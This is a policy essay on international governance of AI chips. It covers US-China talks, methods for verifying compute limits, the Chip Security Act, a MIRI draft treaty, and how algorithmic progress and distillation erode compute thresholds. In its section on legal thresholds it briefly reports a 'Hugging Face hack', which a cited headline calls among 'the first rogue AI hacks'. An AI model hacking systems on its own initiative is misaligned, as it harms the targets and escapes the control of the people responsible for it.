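In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described international compute proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and dependent on technical checks that weren't ready. The United States and China have made progress in talks since then, but not towards trading chips for safety commitments. Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two governments still agreed to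 start a dialogue on the technology (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents (official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that AI needs "minimum guardrails", but Trump said they had not discussed what the minimum should be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The new understanding is broader than President Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should control the use of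 nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how the other could check compliance with it.

Chips were a separate dispute in Shenzhen. Washington had announced its remote-access rule three days earlier, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the disagreement over chips as unresolved. China seems to want relief. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). But Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they may buy. Beijing may care more about preventing new restrictions than about buying chips, and it can use its controls on minerals to press for that. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, before their trade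 truce expires on 10 January.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). That statement is a bigger obstacle to trading chips for safety rules than the vagueness of the guardrails. The United States would be the main supplier of the chips and enforcer of the rules, and its own companies would have the most to comply with.

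Other governments have moved further, but they don't control the chips. On 23 November, after a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), the starting point could be agreement on safety measures, testing and basic oversight. The next day, in a speech reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways of verifying risks.

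Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the participants in Barbados wanted both an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and shared regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of compute. They came close to combining access with safety, but didn't make one a condition of the other, and somebody would still have to supply the GPUs.

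Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Breaking these promises may embarrass a company, but it won't affect the company's access to chips.

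### Objections and replies

Many states would regard the bargain as coercion, since they would have to accept rules to keep buying something they can buy now. Belfield answers that American export controls already affect the worldwide market and will probably continue, and that a Secure Chips Agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. This is a fair answer for China, which the United States has already cut off from the best chips, but a weaker one for Norway, which can still buy them for its own use without promising anything about AI regulation.

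Critics have complained for decades that the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not, and Belfield accepts that a chip agreement would invite the same complaint. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the most exclusive policy a "strategy of control", which would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of American allies. O'Keefe wants membership to be open to most states that accept the terms, but leaves open whether they must be democracies. O'Keefe thinks the agreement would be much weaker without China if China builds an independent chip industry. A country may conclude from this that it should build its own chips first to get good terms.

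Poorer states could lose access to chips without having done anything dangerous. To win certification, a country would need regulators who understand frontier AI, and even the EU has trouble hiring them. Belfield would limit the agreement to large quantities of the most advanced chips, so a national cluster of a few hundred might not be covered. O'Keefe's answer is benefit sharing, with recipients taking the lead in deciding what they need. But O'Keefe reports that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises, and that arms control bodies have often lacked money. It is also a bad sign that the UN has not met its $3 billion target for an AI fund. Benefit sharing would require rich governments to find money every year, whereas withholding chips costs them some sales.

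Earlier controls have also made American promises harder to believe. The United States announced its October 2022 controls without its allies' agreement, despite months of lobbying them, and The Diplomat (2023) questioned whether their cooperation would outlast Biden's presidency. Dutch and Japanese controls did outlast it. But Washington put Singapore on its list of diversion risks eleven months after Singapore joined Pax Silica in December 2025. O'Keefe suggests that members adopt procedures to restrain their most powerful partners. The United States would then have to give up its freedom to change the terms alone, which it has used almost every year since 2022. A formal treaty would make sudden changes harder, but not impossible. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a major Cold War arms control agreement, in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

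## How could limits on compute be checked?

A state that joins an agreement has to worry about its partners cheating as well as leaving. Verification means checking that they keep their promises. For compute, this requires finding out how many AI chips exist, where they are, what they are doing, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. Even if inspectors knew exactly what every registered chip was doing, they could miss a forbidden training run on unregistered ones.

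In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed verification methods and interviewed 18 experts. They considered rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and assumed that a state might try hard to conceal a violation. They concluded that states could eventually check compliance in several largely independent ways, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

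| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Production records and a chip registry | How many chips exist and who should have them | Possible now, but nobody has a complete registry |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | In use |
| On-site inspection | Whether registered chips are present | Possible now |
| Location checks in chips | Roughly where a chip is | Probably feasible, and part of a pending US bill |
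| Network taps and power sensors | Whether a site's activity matches its declarations | In research |
| Training records that an inspector partly recomputes | How a developer trained a model | In research |
| Secure chips that limit use | Whether a forbidden use can happen at all | Years away in a form that would resist a state |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Possibly anything | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

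### Counting the chips

AI chips are easiest to count where they are made. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that probably only two or three TSMC plants can make the logic dies for most AI chips. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under its draft, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and server assembly to the data centre. They would have to do the same for chips made in China's own factories, which would require China's consent.

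Inspectors could compare one supplier's records with another's. Nvidia needs about 47 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory for its 2026 chips. If the memory makers had shipped 100,000 more stacks than the declared chips contain, ordinary packaging losses could explain the 0.2% difference. But at eight stacks per chip, the extra stacks would also be enough for 12,500 undeclared chips. Production records can therefore reveal a secret production line more easily than they can reveal the loss of a few crates.

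A registry would then record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Keeping it accurate is hard because owners resell, move and throw away chips, and some governments, such as Malaysia's, lack proper records of who bought them. The MIRI researchers would count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, since owners could otherwise claim that a missing chip had been scrapped.

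Inspectors can test a registry by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips.

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number of checks)

If 1% of an owner's registered chips are missing, 230 random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 100 chips out of a million are missing, it takes about 23,000 checks for the same chance. Chips that were never registered can't be found this way, because the checks cover only chips in the registry.

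### How small a hidden cluster matters

Large data centres are much easier than small ones to find with satellites and electricity records. The MIRI researchers think intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The table lists these judgements with each cluster's power use and the time it would need for a large training run at 40% utilisation.

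| Hidden H100s | Power before cooling | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 125 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 12.5 megawatts | 3 days | 289 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.25 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 125 kilowatts | 289 days | 79 years | Difficult below this size |

The bottom row matters most for the MIRI draft, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP:

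10^24 ÷ (100 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 289 days

A hundred H100s use less electricity than many supermarkets, so satellite images and electricity records are unlikely to reveal them. Someone who hid them could break the limit in under ten months, or in about half that time with 8-bit arithmetic.

A registry for such a limit would have to be almost perfect. By the end of 2025, vendors had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so a registry that covered 99.9% of it would miss the equivalent of 20,000. One operator with all of those could reach 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours. To prevent any hidden cluster from reaching that total within a year, the registry could miss no more than 79 H100s held by any one operator. If one operator held all the missing chips, the registry would have to be 99.9996% complete. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China is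 more than 3% of all those sold.

If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a cheat would need about 7,900 H100s to complete a training run that exceeded it within a year. The registry could therefore miss up to 0.04% of the world's chips without leaving enough for such a run. A cluster of that size would also draw around 10 megawatts, so intelligence services might well find it without the registry. Missing chips matter less if they are scattered, because a thousand laboratories that each forgot to register one chip couldn't easily train a large model together.

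A low limit catches more of the dangerous models, but checking it means finding clusters so small that outside observation hardly helps. People who want a limit near 10^24 must therefore assume that states will allow unusually extensive inspections on their own territory.

### What are the declared chips doing?

A chip in a registered building may still be used for work its owner has not declared. Baker and colleagues propose attaching monitoring devices to existing clusters after both sides have examined them. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure things like power use. Inspectors could then compare this data with the work the operator had declared.

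The sensors would also have to be precise. Suppose a declared site has 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation, which perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If the sensors can measure this only to within 5%, up to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP a day could go unexplained. An operator that used all of it for a secret run would pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 58 days, or in 14 hours at a site with a million H100s. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the smaller site would need almost 16 years.

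The MIRI draft would therefore also let inspectors restrict how the chips work. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can prevent a cluster from training a large model while still letting it answer users' questions. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, develops a way to check a training run after it has finished. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the part of the model's weights that the chip was holding and record a hash of them, a short fingerprint that practically no other set of weights would produce. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, with its training data, settings and intermediate versions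 of the model.

An inspector would later pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer for the transcript that explains them. To check that the transcript is genuine, the inspector could repeat the stretch of training between one saved version of the model and the next, and see whether the result matches. Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about three days. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, 45 random checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one.

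Some problems with checking training runs remain unsolved. The same run can give slightly different results on different hardware, so inspectors have to allow some mismatch, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues list better tests for deceptive code and data as an open problem. Shavit also found no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips from logging at first.

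Shavit estimated how many inspectors the scheme would need. A 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes that the world's computing power equals 30 million H100s, a level it probably passed in 2026. A lower limit requires more inspections, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would need roughly 2,300 inspectors. The estimate covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a fingerprint from an earlier stage could have come from a legal run. Inspectors could deal with that by setting their own threshold at half the limit.

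Chips already in use are a problem for any method that depends on built-in features. Shavit worried about hundreds of thousands of them in 2023, and there are now millions. One reply is that if the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will provide only about 6% of the world's compute in three years. The MIRI researchers answer that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and by the calculation above a few dozen would be enough to exceed their limit. Taps and sensors are better suited to existing chips because technicians can attach some versions to old machines, but somebody has to find the machines first.

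### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a signal. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It therefore cannot be in China, because even Hainan is more than 1,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delay. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes many false alarms. The proof also depends on the key staying inside the chip.

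The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make a check of this kind compulsory for exported American AI chips. The bill would require the chips to have a security mechanism and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro smuggling case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

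That version is less strict than its name suggests. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and could choose on-site audits instead of signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Shavit's sampling, for example, works only if owners can't predict which chips an inspector will choose. The bill also requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, so companies could argue against anything more ambitious.

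The chip industry's trade association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed the conversation. Still, timing a signed reply takes fairly ordinary technology, and protecting the signing key from a well-equipped owner is probably harder.

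By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip measures, which Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) called a significant endorsement. On 8 December congressional leaders released the negotiated text, which includes the Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that businesses would have to track their chips and that the House could vote within days.

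If the act passes, the US government will know roughly where exported chips are. The act doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, and no one can tell from a chip's location what it is computing. China would therefore learn nothing from it about American training runs, so a treaty between the two countries would need much more.

### Chips that limit their own use

Some engineers want chips that can block forbidden work. In 2024 RAND researchers led by Gabriel Kulp examined a design called offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid licence to run and each licence expires after a set amount of computing. A regulator could then withhold the next licence from an owner who turned inspectors away.

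The same year Aarne, Fist and Withers of the think tank CNAS estimated how long secure hardware would take to develop. They thought good solutions would take two to five years and weaker ones a few months, if the hardware had to withstand a capable state that would cheat only when it expected to get away with it. The MIRI researchers saw no significant progress by late 2025 and thought the work would still take two to five years, which would mean 2027 to 2030. Owners would then have to replace their chips or have them adapted. Baker and colleagues add that a state may not trust security features that a rival's companies designed and made.

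Chinese regulators showed that distrust when they questioned Nvidia about the H20, after American lawmakers had begun proposing location tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips have no remote off-switch and shouldn't have one, because hackers could use it too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that signal-based location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. A chip can report its location without letting anyone shut it down remotely. But the buyer has to trust that a later software update won't add that power, and a chip with offline licensing has an off-switch by design.

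Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could disable chips. They also see advantages in external devices that both sides can inspect. These measures might satisfy the United States and China, which could each insist on a veto, but they offer less to Brazil or Malaysia unless those countries also get a vote.

### A complete design: the MIRI draft

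The MIRI draft combines most of these methods in one treaty led by the United States and China. The draft describes its numbers as best guesses and says there is not yet the political will to adopt the treaty.

| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
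| Clusters to declare | More than 16 H100e, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory |
| National register of these clusters | Due within 120 days, then updated at least every 90 days |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |
| Suspicious sites | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 inspections per country a year |

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which would make cheating very slow. Legitimate hobbyists would be unlikely to own that many. The authors expect clusters this small to be hard to find, and admit that the limit might still have to fall to eight.

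A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, monitor chip factories and declared data centres, and maintain a list of permitted training methods. In an emergency, its director-general could change the FLOP limits for 30 days. It would answer to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any decision, including a decision to disable chips remotely, which the draft allows if nobody can verify how a country is using them. The coalition's other members would be subject to these decisions but would at first have no vote on them.

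The same rule weakens the treaty's most important check, because inspecting a suspicious site requires the council's consent and either power could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look like an admission of guilt, and each government would still have its own spies and satellites. But the country that asked for the inspection would have to decide how to react without one.

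Twenty inspections a year are also very few if there are many false alarms. Suppose analysts screen 10,000 industrial buildings in a country, one of which hides a cluster. Their test spots a real cluster 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms, against at most one true one

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged buildings would contain a cluster, and inspecting them all would take five years. A second test with the same error rate, such as a check of electricity records, would cut the 100 false alarms to about one if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Most false alarms therefore have to be ruled out before anyone asks to enter a building.

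People may be the best source of such leads. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and would have inspectors interview AI researchers. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a smaller scheme that would encourage people to report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Baker and colleagues consider such methods the most ready for use, but say their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A hidden frontier project would need hundreds of staff, while a hundred chips in a military building might need only a few. A state that can keep those few staff from talking can probably also coach them for interviews.

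Companies would object most to what inspectors could see. For a permitted training run above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft requires the developer to submit its training code and give inspectors supervised access to all its data. Inspectors couldn't carry storage devices out of the building, but the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments, so an American company would in effect be showing its methods to the Chinese government. The draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, but considers racing towards superintelligence the greater danger.

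Shavit, and Baker and colleagues, propose ways for inspectors to learn whether a training run was legal without taking away the model or the data. A developer could hand over only hashes at first, and the recomputation could take place on a small cluster that both sides guard. If this works, it would remove one of the strongest commercial objections to inspection. Nobody has yet shown that it can withstand a state determined to cheat or to steal the model or data.

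## How long will compute remain a usable lever?

Even inspectors who knew what every chip was doing could enforce only a limit on the number of operations. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so the models permitted under a fixed limit get better every year. Controlling chips therefore becomes less useful over time, at least to a government that wants to keep a particular capability out of other people's hands. The data on how fast this happens are poor.

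### How fast training gets cheaper

The best-known recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Such trends are hard to measure because tests go out of date. An exam that stumped the models of 2022 may be too easy to tell two models of 2025 apart. Ho and colleagues therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using 1,324 results and a simple assumption:

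expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − test's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took both an easy test and a hard one link the two. The next step relates capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the training methods are. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of a family share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

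annual efficiency gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Small errors in k change the answer a lot. One Llama family implies a fourfold gain each year and another implies a twentyfold gain, while the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The table applies some of these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. At sixfold a year, the compute required falls by a factor of 216 (6^3) in three years.

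| Annual gain | FLOP needed three years later | Time on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 8 years |
| Fourfold | 1.6 × 10^24 | 45 days |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 days |
| Twentyfold | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 hours |

A thousand H100s is about the size of cluster that the MIRI researchers weren't sure intelligence services could find. At the $5.60 an hour used earlier, the 10^26 run costs $390 million today. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, matching that run would cost $1.8 million in three years, even if the price of computing doesn't fall.

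These figures assume that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this assumption, and there is reason to doubt it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, one method improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. If real methods behave like that, someone with a small hidden cluster gets much less out of each advance than the table suggests.

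Anthropic provided some rare direct evidence on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to recent growth in capabilities, but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. When President Biden chose 10^26 FLOP as a reporting threshold in 2023, no known model had reached it, and it was meant to catch the next generation. Many models of that generation are still below the threshold three years later.

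backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news very bad for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Some of those plans would let everyone publish better algorithms, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That is a fair point, and 10^26 FLOP is in any case a lot. A developer who got by on a fifth of it would still need 10,000 H100s for two months, as well as methods that Anthropic hasn't published.

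### What this does to thresholds in law

Lawmakers mostly use compute to decide which models deserve attention, a less demanding use than banning them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue over $500 million. New York and Illinois have since also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

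At sixfold a year, a developer could now match a 10^25 FLOP model from August 2024, when the EU's law came into force, with about 1.5 × 10^23. To keep covering the same capability, lawmakers would have to lower the number constantly. Even a tenfold cut doesn't last long:

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended such a cut since June, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that the higher threshold could miss capable models and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules. California said the hack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). But the law also limits which kinds of incident developers must report, so a lower compute threshold might not have been enough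 to cover the hack. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which uses the 10^25 line, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reprinted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A run of that size now costs about $39 million at the rental price above, too much for most start-ups, but it will get cheaper as chips improve. Sacks and McCandlish are both right about a fixed line. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross it with unremarkable models, and as algorithms improve, a growing number of dangerous models will stay under it. Raising the line would spare more small companies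 but miss more dangerous models, and lowering it would do the reverse. A revenue test like California's protects small companies better, although it would exempt a dangerous developer with little revenue.

The EU can adjust its law more easily than California can. The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on grounds such as test results or the number of users, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk. California's technology department must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions the state still has to make.

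Compute could also serve as a first filter, followed by other tests. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers limit themselves by pretraining loss, the model's error at predicting text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms reduce loss, as does more compute, so a loss limit would catch efficient models that a FLOP limit misses. However, Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach the model to solve problems and write code.

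### Getting the capability without the big training run

Algorithmic progress at least takes time. Distillation can be much quicker, because the student model learns from the answers, and sometimes the written reasoning, of a stronger teacher. DeepSeek published a clear demonstration in January 2025. It trained an existing model with 32 billion weights on 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model, and the student then scored 73% on a hard school mathematics contest. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a model of that size yielded 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took

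6 × (32 × 10^9) × (800,000 × 5,000) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

or about five hours on 100 H100s. No compute threshold under discussion would notice.

How much Chinese developers owe to distilling American models is disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, only about 150,000 of them by DeepSeek. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Meituan used to train LongCat 2.0. That is too little to account for the models' general knowledge, but it could account for much of their skill at coding or acting as agents, which developers add late in training with far fewer examples. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was reportedly delayed after American companies tightened their defences, which suggests that distillation matters to at least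 one developer.

A student model still needs a teacher and a good base model, which somebody has to pay for. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American developers would therefore slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil from and less worth stealing. New York's legislature anticipated distillation in the bill it passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The computing for DeepSeek's small student would have cost far less.

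When a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without training it. A model with a trillion weights fits on thirteen H100s, so anyone with two ordinary AI servers can run one, and even the MIRI draft, the strictest treaty proposal, would let a cluster of that size go undeclared. Open-weight models have lately been about four months behind the best closed ones. If that continues, a rule that stops a country from training a frontier model only delays its access to an equally capable one by about four months, unless the rule also stops the release. A country that steals the weights avoids even that delay.

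A determined developer could also split a training run among many small sites. Normally this is too slow over the internet, because the chips have to share their results after every step. Suppose two sites train a model with 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, over a connection of one gigabit per second. Sending the 20 gigabytes takes 160 seconds. If each step takes ten seconds of computing, the chips are busy 6% of the time. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that groups of machines can work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the chips would be busy 97% of the time.

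Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train a 10-billion-weight model with up to 112 H100s on three continents. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, that run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times less than 10^26. Larger models are harder to split because each site has to hold the whole model and its training data structures. At roughly 16 bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model needs at least 200 H100s at each site. Fifty such sites would have 10,000 H100s in total and could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month if splitting the work didn't slow them down. Each would draw only about 250 kilowatts, which would make them hard to find for inspectors who look for large buildings. But each site would have its own electricity bill, many more people would know about the project, and the organiser would still have to obtain 10,000 chips.

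The last way round a training limit is to spend more on inference. A model can think for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, and something such as a proof checker can recognise a correct answer, fifty independent attempts will succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A model well below a training threshold could therefore do things that regulators thought only larger models could do. But it would use fifty times as much compute for each problem, so this method weakens training limits while making chips more valuable.

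### Why the leaders may stay ahead

The main reply is that efficiency also helps the people with the most chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, which makes a given capability cheaper, from a performance effect, which gives more capability for a given budget. As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to a standard level of accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But by 2021 the developers who had spent the most in 2017 were training much better models.

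If a capability would need 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and that requirement falls sixfold a year, three developers with fixed budgets of different sizes would reach it at very different times.

| Largest run the developer can afford | When it reaches the capability | What the leader's budget is then worth, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.3 years | 10^27 |
| 10^24 | 3.9 years | 10^29 |
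| 10^22 | 6.4 years | 10^31 |

The leader always has the equivalent of 100 times as much compute as the second developer. Under these assumptions, the time that passes before a follower catches up with any given capability is

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(annual efficiency gain)

By this formula, faster progress shortens the lag even if the compute ratio stays the same, which weakens the reply. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts America's compute advantage over China at nine to one. If the two countries' best developers had compute in that ratio, the lag would be about 15 months with sixfold progress a year and nine months with twentyfold progress. The measured gap has averaged seven months. Part of the difference may come from distillation and published research, and part may arise because a country's total compute is a poor guide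 to how much any single company can put into a training run. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research, which would leave less time between the first dangerous model and the hundredth.

Pilz and colleagues relax their assumptions in ways that make the lag longer or shorter. Leaders have lengthened it by increasing their spending faster than anyone else and by no longer publishing their best methods, which now spread mainly when employees change jobs. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. The lag disappears if a model's weights are released or stolen. Others also catch up in fields where performance has a ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader in that field has almost no room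 to improve.

The value of a lead also depends on the type of danger. In software security, the company with the best model can look for flaws and help fix them before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. In biology, where the attacker may have the advantage, a 15-month lead only postpones the problem, because a better protein model won't necessarily help anyone find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

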